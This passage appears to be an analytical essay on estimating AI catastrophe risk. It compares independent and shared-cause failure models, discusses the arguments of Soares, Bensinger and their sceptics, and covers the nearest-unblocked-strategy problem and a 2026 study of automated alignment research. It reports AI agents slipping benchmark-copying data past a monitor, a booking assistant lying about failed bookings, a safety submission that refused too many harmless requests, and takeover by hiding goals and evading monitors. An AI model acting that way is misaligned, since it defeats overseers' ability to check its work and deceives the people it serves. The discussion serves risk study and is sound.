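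One way to check someone's list is to ask how likely each failure would be if none of the earlier ones had occurred. In the model, this probability falls from 20 percent to 9, 6 and then about 5 percent, because each failure that doesn't occur makes the root cause less likely. Someone who answers 20 percent for every failure has assumed that the failures are independent, perhaps without meaning to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes several routes to catastrophe but does not combine them into a total because the routes overlap and affect one another.

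The average number of failures is two in all three cases, but a shared cause makes them more likely to happen together. The probability of five or more failures is 3 percent if they are independent and 20 percent in the model. The lower total of 52 percent is therefore reassuring only if a single failure is enough for disaster, because a shared cause makes disaster more likely if it takes several failures at once.

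### When the root is nearly certain

A pessimist can accept all this and reply that the shared cause is almost certainly present. The table shows the probability of at least one failure for lists of different lengths.

| Failures on the list | Independent, 20% each | Root 20% likely | Root 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 2 | 36% | 27% | 92% |
| 5 | 67% | 38% | 96% |
| 10 | 89% | 52% | 97% |
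| 20 | 99% | 71% | 98% |

If the root cause has a probability of 95 percent, each failure has a probability of 76 percent, so the individual risks are no longer the same. The pessimist's total is high, but little of it comes from the length of the list, since going from two entries to twenty adds only 6 percentage points.

So a pessimist who believes the dangers share a cause has to defend the figure of 95 percent, and adding more dangers to the list won't help. A longer list would persuade someone who thought the dangers were separate, but that person would be disagreeing with the pessimist about the shared cause.

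### Failures that appear and failures that do not

In the model, finding one failure raises the probability of the root from 20 to 80 percent. A failure is 16 times as likely with the root as without it (0.8 / 0.05), so finding one multiplies the odds of the root by 16, from 0.25 (0.2 / 0.8) to 4 (0.8 / 0.2).

A failure that had a fair chance to appear and didn't multiplies the odds by 0.2 / 0.95, or about 0.21. Five of these reduce the root's probability to

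0.25 × 0.21⁵ ≈ 0.0001

or about 0.01 percent. The same five absences would take a pessimist from 95 percent to less than 1 percent. A shared cause thus makes a pessimistic view much easier to refute than a list of separate dangers. If the ten failures were independent, the absence of five would tell us nothing about the rest, and the chance of at least one more would remain 67 percent. In the model it falls from 38 to 23 percent.

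The absence of the five failures is weaker evidence against a shared root cause if they were unlikely to have appeared yet. Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear only in far more capable systems. Let v be the probability that a failure would already be visible in today's systems if it were going to occur at all. The table gives the probability of the shared root cause, given that none of the five failures has been observed.

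| v | Starting from 20% | Starting from 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 93% |
| 0 | 20% | 95% |

An observed failure is equally strong evidence however small v is, because both the 0.8 and the 0.05 shrink by the same factor and their ratio stays at 16. A pessimist can therefore consistently treat early failures as strong evidence and early good behaviour as weak evidence. The pessimist would be cheating, however, to choose v after seeing the results, or to call today's systems too weak to be informative only when they behave well.

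There might also be a single reason why none of the five failures has appeared yet. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that today's systems are below some threshold of ability, in which case none of the five could have appeared, and that otherwise all five had a fair chance of appearing. Their absence then lowers the root's probability from 20 percent to only 12 percent, because being below the threshold would explain all five absences. If each failure separately had a 50 percent chance of being visible, the root's probability would fall to 2 percent.

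In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued that training on human feedback would probably work, partly because existing models are nice and friendly. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that Sydney (an early Microsoft chatbot), GPT-4o and Grok had repeatedly behaved badly, and that models mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm. The blogger conceded that the models had been not so much nice as lacking in agency, meaning they did little on their own initiative. If that is right, their good behaviour was not a fair test of whether they would seek power.

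But Harms also says that he would not believe current language models were aligned even if every check for misbehaviour found none, which amounts to setting v close to zero. He may be right, but his confidence then has to come from arguments about training and human values, because good behaviour in present models could hardly change it.

Some failures also get a fairer chance to appear than others. Flattery needs only a rater who likes it, so any chatbot trained on ratings gives it a fair chance, and it has appeared. An attempt to take over may need a system that expects to succeed. Reward hacking and deception have appeared too, but multiplying the odds by 16 for each would be wrong, because the factor of 16 is invented and the experiments on raters, rewards and personas suggest that these failures have partly different causes.

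### Routes and safeguards in one calculation

The model can also describe ten safeguards that each fail with a probability of 20 percent. If they are independent, all ten fail together about once in ten million cases. If they share the root, all ten fail in about 2 percent of cases. Dung and Mai warn about this effect. A shared cause also explains the fall from 89 to 52 percent, because it raises the probability that no safeguards fail as well as the probability that all of them do.

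A catastrophe requires both a failure and safeguards that miss it. Suppose there are ten possible failures, each with a 20 percent chance of occurring, and three safeguards, each with a 20 percent chance of failing. In this model, a catastrophe happens if at least one failure occurs and all three safeguards fail. Where events share a root cause, that cause affects them as it does in the ten-failure model.

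| What shares a root | At least one failure | All safeguards fail | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| The failures | 52% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| The safeguards | 89% | 10% | 9% |
| Each group, with separate roots | 52% | 10% | 5% |
| Both groups, with the same root | 52% | 10% | 10% |

A shared cause that affects only the failures nearly halves the risk. If it also disables the safeguards, the risk is about 14 times what it would be if everything were independent, even though the chance of at least one failure has fallen. Most of that increase comes from the safeguards failing together.

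The exact figures depend on invented inputs, but the comparison is useful for judging the claim that alignment has one underlying difficulty. A single difficulty could be good or bad news, depending mainly on whether it also makes the monitors, tests and reviewers fail. Weak human evaluation plausibly would, but a quirk of one training method might not, because other methods could detect it.

### Soares's conditions for survival

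Nate Soares, posting as So8res, supports his figure of more than 90 percent with about fifteen things that have to go right:

- Four concern the state of the world. For example, a leading organisation must know a way of using AI that would prevent catastrophe, and governments must not get in the way.
- Five concern technical work, such as spotting every lethal problem early enough to solve it.
- Six concern the organisation that builds AGI first, which must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones and avoid leaking its methods.

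If humanity must meet all fifteen conditions to survive, and has an independent 80 percent chance of meeting each one, its chance of survival is 3.5 percent. Soares does not calculate this way, because he thinks humanity's general competence affects whether it meets each condition, and that the chance he has misjudged this competence keeps the probability of survival above some minimum.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that humanity is competent, in which case it meets every condition. Otherwise it has a 78 percent chance of meeting each one, which keeps the average chance per condition at about 80 percent. The probability of survival is then 12 percent with fifteen conditions and 10 percent with thirty, so the list hardly matters, as he says.

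But the floor holds only if competence is enough to meet every condition. If a competent humanity met each condition only 98 percent of the time, thirty conditions would lower the probability of survival to between 5 and 6 percent. A long list of problems can still give Soares's argument some support, but only if it shows that the problems would often defeat competent people too.

As evidence of low competence, he cites the American government's response to COVID, in which it banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment, and the small, mostly unproductive field of alignment research. This is evidence about institutions under pressure, but it is not clear that a single measure of competence applies to both a health agency and an AI company. OpenAI's discovery of problems in GPT-6.1 Astra before release meets one of his conditions, that people inside the organisation detect warning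 signs. In the example, one such success raises the probability of competence only from 10 to 12.5 percent, because an incompetent humanity would usually succeed too. It would take nine successes in a row to pass 50 percent.

The list's conclusion is less secure than the post's title suggests, for two reasons. First, Soares admits that some conditions can substitute for others. A very good technical solution might make up for a badly run team, for example, so missing one condition does not always mean ruin. Second, the commenter titotal pointed out that Soares leaves out a premise, that an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity. The chance of ruin has to be multiplied by the probability of that premise. If it were only 50 percent likely, the 88 percent chance of ruin in the example would become 44 percent.

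### Bensinger's chain of premises

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at MIRI who helped edit his post, replied to titotal that human scientific ability is an accident of evolution and that machines should be able to surpass it easily. He cited AlphaGo Zero, which took around 72 hours of play against itself to surpass what people had learned about Go in some 2,500 years. Go has fixed rules and an AI can practise it freely, so this is better evidence about the limits of human skill than about how an AI would fare against human armies and governments.

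Elsewhere, Bensinger has set out the case for ruin as a chain of premises that all have to hold. In plain words, it runs like this:

1. AIs that can do science at a human level, understand their situation and do not value human survival will want to kill everyone if they can.
2. Without a breakthrough in alignment, such AIs will not value human survival.
3. Developers will soon make some of them capable enough to kill everyone.
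4. No breakthrough in alignment or in global coordination will come in time.

A further step in the chain is that these claims together make ruin very likely. Bensinger presents the chain as an aid to discussion, because people who expect ruin mostly base that view on many separate lines of evidence.

When an argument needs all its premises to be true, positive dependence between them raises the probability that they all are. If each of the four premises has a probability of 90 percent, the probability that all four are true is 66 percent if they are independent, and 90 percent if they are either all true or all false. They are clearly linked, since the first three all assume that no alignment breakthrough occurs. A single breakthrough could defeat several of them at once, and the lack of one supports them all.

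Correlation therefore weakens a careless reading of Soares's list and strengthens Bensinger's chain, although the list and the chain support the same conclusion. The chain also makes it easier to see where to disagree. Bensinger predicts only "weakly" that there will be no breakthroughs, and says the fourth premise is stronger than he needs, because a breakthrough might still be insufficient. A probability calculated from the chain should therefore use the chance of a sufficient breakthrough.

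### The multiple-stage fallacy

Sceptics often use chains too, to argue that catastrophe is unlikely because many things would have to go wrong. Yudkowsky calls the typical mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver divided Trump's path into six stages, gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 percent overall. By late March Trump had passed four stages. Silver's method would then have given him at most a 25 percent chance, but prediction markets gave him 75 percent.

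A shared cause explains most of the gap. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that Trump had much stronger support than pundits believed. If he did, he had a 95 percent chance of passing each stage, and if he didn't, he had a 45 percent chance. His average chance at each stage is still 50 percent, but his chance of passing all six is 8 percent, compared with 1.6 percent if the stages were independent. After four successes, his chance of passing the last two is 68 percent. A forecaster could therefore consistently give him a low chance in August and a high one in March, provided they updated their forecast after each stage.

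*Multiple stage fallacy* identifies three errors in arguments that multiply the probabilities of successive stages. People don't condition each probability on the earlier stages having happened. They overlook other routes to the outcome, such as Trump winning enough delegates to avoid a contested convention. They also prefer middling estimates, which can make any outcome look improbable if there are enough stages.

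Yudkowsky's conclusion that nobody should use the method goes too far, because multiplying correctly conditioned probabilities is valid and the mistakes lie in the estimates. He had cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds of cryonics (freezing people in the hope of later revival) as an "egregious" example. Kaufman's reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, concedes that the method is open to misuse. A ban would also have to cover lists of dangers, where the third error raises the estimated chance of failure. For example, fifty independent failures at a modest-looking 5 percent each give a 92 percent chance of at least one.

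### Sceptics' lists of barriers

Bentham's Bulldog used five stages. He gives a 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, 70 percent that ordinary training aligns them, 70 percent that better methods work if it doesn't, 60 percent that people shut down dangerous AI after near misses, and 20 percent that a misaligned superintelligence couldn't defeat humanity anyway. The chance that every barrier fails is

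0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 percent, which he regards as alarmingly high. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said that he had conditioned each estimate on the failure of the earlier barriers.

Harms was not convinced. The blogger had also appealed to an "outside view" of each step, a general sense of how uncertain such claims are. Harms argued that this approach goes wrong once someone is imagining a specific world in which several things have already failed. He showed that it can also produce a high estimate of extinction risk. A 99 percent chance of surviving each year sounds reasonable, but it implies a 63 percent chance of extinction over a century.

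The second and third barriers look especially likely to share a weakness. If ordinary training failed because developers couldn't tell what goals a model had learned, the same problem might well cause the better methods to fail too, and it could also hide the near misses that are supposed to trigger a shutdown. Raising the failure probability of the third and fourth barriers to 60 percent each would triple the blogger's total to 7.8 percent. He could still be right, but his total is sensitive to two estimates that are very hard to make.

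In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) applied the method to an earlier question, whether AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less will exist by 2043. They estimated the probability of each step assuming the previous ones had happened, and reached a total of 0.4 percent. They added that a total above 10 percent seems to require estimates that feel unreasonably high. That feeling is a poor guide, because a long chain needs high estimates to reach even a moderate total. With ten steps, a total of 50 percent requires an average of 93 percent per step.

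titotal's own sceptical argument has only two main parts. He pictures two bullseyes, one for AI that doesn't want to kill or enslave humanity and one for AI that could conquer the planet. He expects developers to hit the first before the second. Human extinction requires an AI with both the motive and the ability. If each had a probability of 20 percent, independence would give 4 percent, but two failures with a shared root in the ten-failure model occur together 13 percent of the time. Training on long, independent projects could be such a root, if it gave a system both the skills for a takeover and reasons to attempt one.

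He allows for correlation, but also describes how one failure could make later ones less likely, a possibility that every version of the ten-failure model excludes. An AI with the motive but not the ability might attack and lose, after which people would tighten security and spend more on safety. OpenAI's two-week pause in training after the Hugging Face attack was a mild response of this kind. His two bullseyes don't settle the real dispute, which is whether such responses keep pace with the abilities of new systems.

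Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give a more systematic version in *AI Survival Stories*. They describe four ways humanity could survive: AI progress stalls for technical reasons, people ban dangerous research, powerful AIs turn out to have safe goals, or people reliably detect and disable the unsafe ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 90 percent chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the risk of destruction is 0.01 percent. If each has a 10 percent chance, the risk is 66 percent. These two estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 6,561. The paper describes this as a disagreement about the chance of survival, but the estimates of survival, 99.99 and 34 percent, differ by a factor of about three.

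Cappelen and colleagues' moderate optimist gives each story a 50 percent chance of failing and gets a risk of 6.25 percent. The calculation is valid because they define each probability as conditional on the earlier stories having failed. But using the same 50 percent for every story should make a reader suspicious, because if the stories share a weakness, each failure should lower our confidence in those that remain. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is unusually hard to restrain, in which case each story fails 80 percent of the time, and that otherwise each fails 20 percent of the time. The first story then has a 50 percent chance of failing. If the earlier stories have failed, the chance rises to 68 percent for the second, 76 percent for the third and 79 percent for the fourth. The overall risk is 21 percent, more than three times the moderate optimist's figure.

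Leonard Dung argues in a commentary that a list of survival stories will overestimate the risk if it omits a way to survive, such as many powerful misaligned AIs keeping one another in check, while a list of dangers will underestimate the risk if it omits a way to fail. He therefore treats the first list as giving an upper limit on the risk and the second a lower limit, and recommends making both. If the lower limit is above the upper limit, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

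This is good advice, but the limits hold only if the probabilities for the listed items are right. Treating linked barriers as independent can give an "upper limit" of 6 percent when the true risk is 21 percent, and treating linked dangers as independent can give a "lower limit" of 89 percent when the true risk is 52 percent. So if the two limits contradict each other, someone may have ignored a shared cause, even if both lists are complete.

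## Checking whether failure survives the repair of one problem

People who expect alignment to fail often say that solving one problem wouldn't be enough, because the others would still lead to disaster. In philosophers' terms, they think failure is overdetermined, meaning that removing any one of its causes wouldn't prevent it.

The standard example has two assassins who shoot the same man at the same moment, each with a fatal shot. If either assassin had not fired, the man would still have died. Andreas and Guenther (2022) define dependence counterfactually: one event depends on another if and only if the first would not have occurred without the second. By that definition, the death depends on neither shot, although each was enough to kill, which is a problem for the natural idea that an effect depends on its cause.

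Now suppose the second assassin only watches, and will shoot only if the first one fails. The first kills the man, so the second never fires. Only the first assassin caused the death, but stopping him wouldn't have saved the man. Philosophers call this preemption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* says that doubts about preemption led David Lewis, who developed the best-known counterfactual theory, to revise it radically.

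The difference affects what a developer can find by testing. If two faults are both active, tests can reveal the second before anyone repairs the first. A backup fault appears only after that repair, so others may remain even when a developer has fixed every known problem.

Failure might survive the repair of one problem for two reasons. There may be many separate problems, each enough to cause disaster, or a single underlying cause may produce a new problem whenever one is fixed. Fixing one problem achieves little in either case, but if there is a single underlying cause, removing it could prevent disaster.

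### Patches and the next-best plan

Yudkowsky calls the one-root problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on a reference site for alignment ideas, illustrates it with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, and then to inventing a drug that isn't on their list. When they penalise all forced drugging by the AI, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, and then to advertise heroin. After one more patch it goes back to helping with the rubbish, and all seems well. Later, once nobody can edit it against its will, it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

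The patches achieve so little because blocking one plan leaves others that score nearly as high. Suppose the AI's objective gives heroin 100 points, cocaine 98, a new drug 97 and honest help 60. A large penalty on heroin lowers the best available score only from 100 to 98. The AI chooses honest help only after the programmers have blocked every plan that scores above 60, including plans that nobody has thought of yet.

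According to Arbital, the problem arises only when the AI is searching for whatever best serves its goal and the possible plans are too varied for anyone to list. Banning the centre square in noughts and crosses works because anyone can check the other eight. The objective also has to fall short of what people want. A chess program doesn't need endless patches, because it has an exact definition of winning.

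In the comments, Christiano accepts the basic point but thinks a system that maximises a stated goal minus a list of exceptions looks "totally doomed", so he expects reasonable people to build something else. Yudkowsky suspects that advanced systems will end up maximising something over a wide range of options, whatever their designers call it.

A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes how Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a naval wargame in the early 1980s. It used warships as fuel tenders, so that damaged ships could swap places with fresh ones behind the lines. The organisers changed the rules to slow the swap down, but by Lenat's account the changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself to avoid making the fleet less agile. The booking assistant in Williams and colleagues'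 experiment did something similar when it stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking customers out of booking.

### Soares's verdicts on research plans

*On how various plans miss the hard bits* is Soares's sequel to his post on the generalization gap. He calls a solution to the gap "necessary but not sufficient", so he thinks alignment would still fail if we solved either the gap alone or everything except the gap. He goes through more than a dozen research plans, mostly in imagined conversations with the people behind them, and warns that he has probably misunderstood some of the plans.

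One of the plans is Truthful AI, which Soares associates with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. If AIs were truthful, people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares objects that the plan doesn't explain how to make an AI truthful, or how to keep it truthful through the sharp left turn. He thinks that nobody knows how to build an AI that would reliably go on making diamonds after the turn, and that truth is much harder to specify than diamond. Even if an AI stayed truthful, people would still have to make it corrigible.

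Soares is also pessimistic about eliciting latent knowledge. In the version he considers, developers train a second system to report what the first one knows, including any thoughts of deception, and then train away the bad behaviour. He expects two problems at the leap. First, the AI's new abilities may not come from training, much as modern technology came from human culture rather than genes, so further training may not correct the AI quickly enough. Second, the second system may no longer be able to read the AI's concepts. If it kept up by making the same leap, developers would have to keep it honest too, which is the difficulty he found in Truthful AI.

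This last step is an argument for a single common cause, since the repair moves the problem into another component. By Soares's count, at least nine of about fifteen approaches either assume the key problems away or try to avoid them. Most of these verdicts rely on the sharp left turn, so they are not nine independent reasons for pessimism. A reader who doubts that this turn will happen has a reason to doubt most of them at once.

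One of the people behind Truthful AI replied in the comments that the project had never tried to solve the hard part of alignment, but that it might put society in a better position to solve it and might attract talented people who would not otherwise have worked on anything related. The commenter couldn't yet see the hard part clearly, and worried that attacking it too early would produce work that missed the point. This is a fair answer to the objection that the project wouldn't be enough, since almost no single project would be. Projects are better judged by how much of the risk they would remove.

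### Recalculating the total without one item

Nuclear engineers have measures for this. In a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined a safety feature's "risk reduction worth" as its importance in reducing the risk further. They also measured how important a feature is in keeping the risk at its present level. The NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* names two measures that analysts commonly use to sort a plant's components into categories before deciding which need special treatment.

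To apply the idea to a failure list, set the probability of one entry to zero and recalculate the total:

importance = 1 − (risk without the item / present risk)

With ten independent failures at 20 percent each, one complete repair lowers the chance of at least one failure from 89 percent to

1 − 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.87

or 87 percent, so each entry has an importance of about 3 percent. The ten importances add up to only 30 percent, even though repairing all ten entries would remove the whole risk. The shortfall is a sign of overdetermination, because in many cases where one failure would have occurred, another would have occurred anyway.

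The ten-failure model has a root cause to remove as well.

| Case | At least one failure now | After repairing one failure | After removing the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent failures | 89% | 87% | no root |
| Ten-failure model, root 20% likely | 52% | 50% | 40% |
| Same model, root 95% likely | 97% | 97% | 40% |

Removing the root still leaves a 40 percent chance of at least one failure, because each of the ten failures has a separate 5 percent chance of occurring without it. Removing the root changes nothing in the 80 percent of cases where it was absent. In the other 20 percent, it lowers the chance of at least one failure from near certainty to 40 percent, which reduces the overall risk by about 12 percentage points. If each failure had only a 1 percent chance of occurring without the root, the remaining risk would be about 10 percent.

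The bottom row applies to a pessimist who is nearly sure the root is present. On that view, repairing one entry barely lowers the risk, but removing the root lowers it by 57 points. Believing in one shared cause therefore gives little support to the claim that no single repair could help much.

### Ten failures and some automated researchers

These calculations assume complete repairs, but real repairs are partial. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, when they had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten failures. These included deception, sycophancy, reward hacking, power-seeking and more ordinary faults such as social bias.

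For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a small open model, and shared the results. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure, and the score for each benchmark was

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

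The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and hid one more benchmark from the agents to test whether the repair would carry over to it.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven failures for which experienced human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, although the humans could not revise theirs after seeing results.

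Some failures shrank much more than others. The researchers used Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios to bring out bad behaviour and scores the worst of it from 1 to 10. After three-turn conversations, the average score fell from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception and from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is reading.

In another experiment, the agents had only one prompt-injection benchmark to improve on, and their best method closed 71 percent of the gap on it. The same method closed 2 percent of the gap on a second benchmark for the same failure and worsened performance on a third. A repair this narrow is what we would expect from a patch if Yudkowsky's argument is right.

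The researchers also found that agents cheated in some way in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts. In ten cases, an agent that was forbidden to use benchmark data created training examples that copied a benchmark's format and tried to get them past the monitor. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

### Whether one repair changed the other failures

The main experiments can't show whether failure survives the repair of one problem, because they measured only the failure the agents were trying to fix. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two longer searches on larger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, and scored ten kinds of misbehaviour together. This set differed from the earlier ten, keeping deception and sycophancy but adding categories such as self-harm and harassment.

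On the smaller model, 116 of 340 submissions improved all ten scores, as did 141 of 227 on the larger one. Small trade-offs were common. For example, 135 submissions on the smaller model reduced resistance to helping with harmful activities. But only two submissions across both searches made any score significantly worse.

The serious trade-off was with helpfulness. The top submission on the smaller model scored 48, more than twice the winner's 22, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. Refusing more requests was the easiest way to look safer, and they had ruled it out in advance.

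The joint improvements may not reflect a shared cause. The search rewarded methods for improving all ten scores, so the winning methods may have treated ten separate problems at once. A better test would train a model against sycophancy alone and then measure the other nine problems. The result might still be hard to interpret, because in MacDiarmid and colleagues' models, changing how training framed reward hacking reduced wider misalignment even though the hacking continued.

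Chen and colleagues are careful about what they claim. An earlier version of their report was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and in the later title they dropped "reliably" and added "well-characterized". They say the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in use. They also didn't test whether the repairs last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training most likely to bring reward hacking back. Their check on general abilities could detect a collapse but not a modest decline, and scores for following instructions fell in all ten main experiments.

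### If repairs teach something

The argument that failure survives the repair of any one problem usually assumes that the repair leaves the other problems unchanged. On that assumption, solving one of ten independent problems lowers the total probability of failure only from 89 to 87 percent. If solving it also taught researchers enough to halve the probability of each of the others, the total would fall to 61 percent.

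Armstrong suggests training an AI to infer what its patches have in common. He imagines a cleaning robot that is patched after breaking a white vase, then a blue one, then a red one, and that should learn from these patches not to break vases of any colour. Chen and colleagues' results give this idea some support, because methods that had to improve several varied benchmarks also worked on a hidden one, while methods tuned to a single benchmark didn't. But they chose hidden benchmarks that tested the same mechanism as the visible ones. They note that a repair for lying under pressure might not work on a model that lies because someone told it to.

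The general lesson can also be wrong. Armstrong worries that an AI might learn to manipulate the person who supplies the patches. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research by AI agents could look compelling but contain critical undetected errors, leaving people confident in a system that isn't aligned. Such a false repair lowers the estimated risk without lowering the real one. Even sound lessons may stop working after the leap in capabilities that Soares expects.

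Researchers also don't have to rely on one repair. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano points out that any one of several routes could lead to success, just as any one of several dangers could lead to failure. Soares partly agrees. He says that a hundred fairly uncorrelated research programmes aimed at the central problem would make him think the odds might be favourable. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87 percent. But if all hundred shared a flaw that was 90 percent likely to make them all fail, that chance couldn't exceed 10 percent.

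### If one failure is not enough

The argument also assumes that each remaining problem is enough to cause disaster on its own. Suppose instead that disaster requires at least five failures at once. If the ten failures are independent, repairing one lowers the probability of disaster by two-fifths, from 3.3 to 2.0 percent. In the ten-failure model with a shared root, repairing one failure leaves the probability at about 20 percent. Removing the root cuts it to less than 0.01 percent, even though a 40 percent chance of at least one failure remains.

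Some combinations of problems are even easier to break. If an AI can take over only when it has a harmful goal, hides that goal from its developers and gets past their monitors, reliably preventing any one of the three would prevent the takeover. Listing the goal, the deception and the faulty monitors as separate dangers wrongly suggests that each could cause the takeover on its own.
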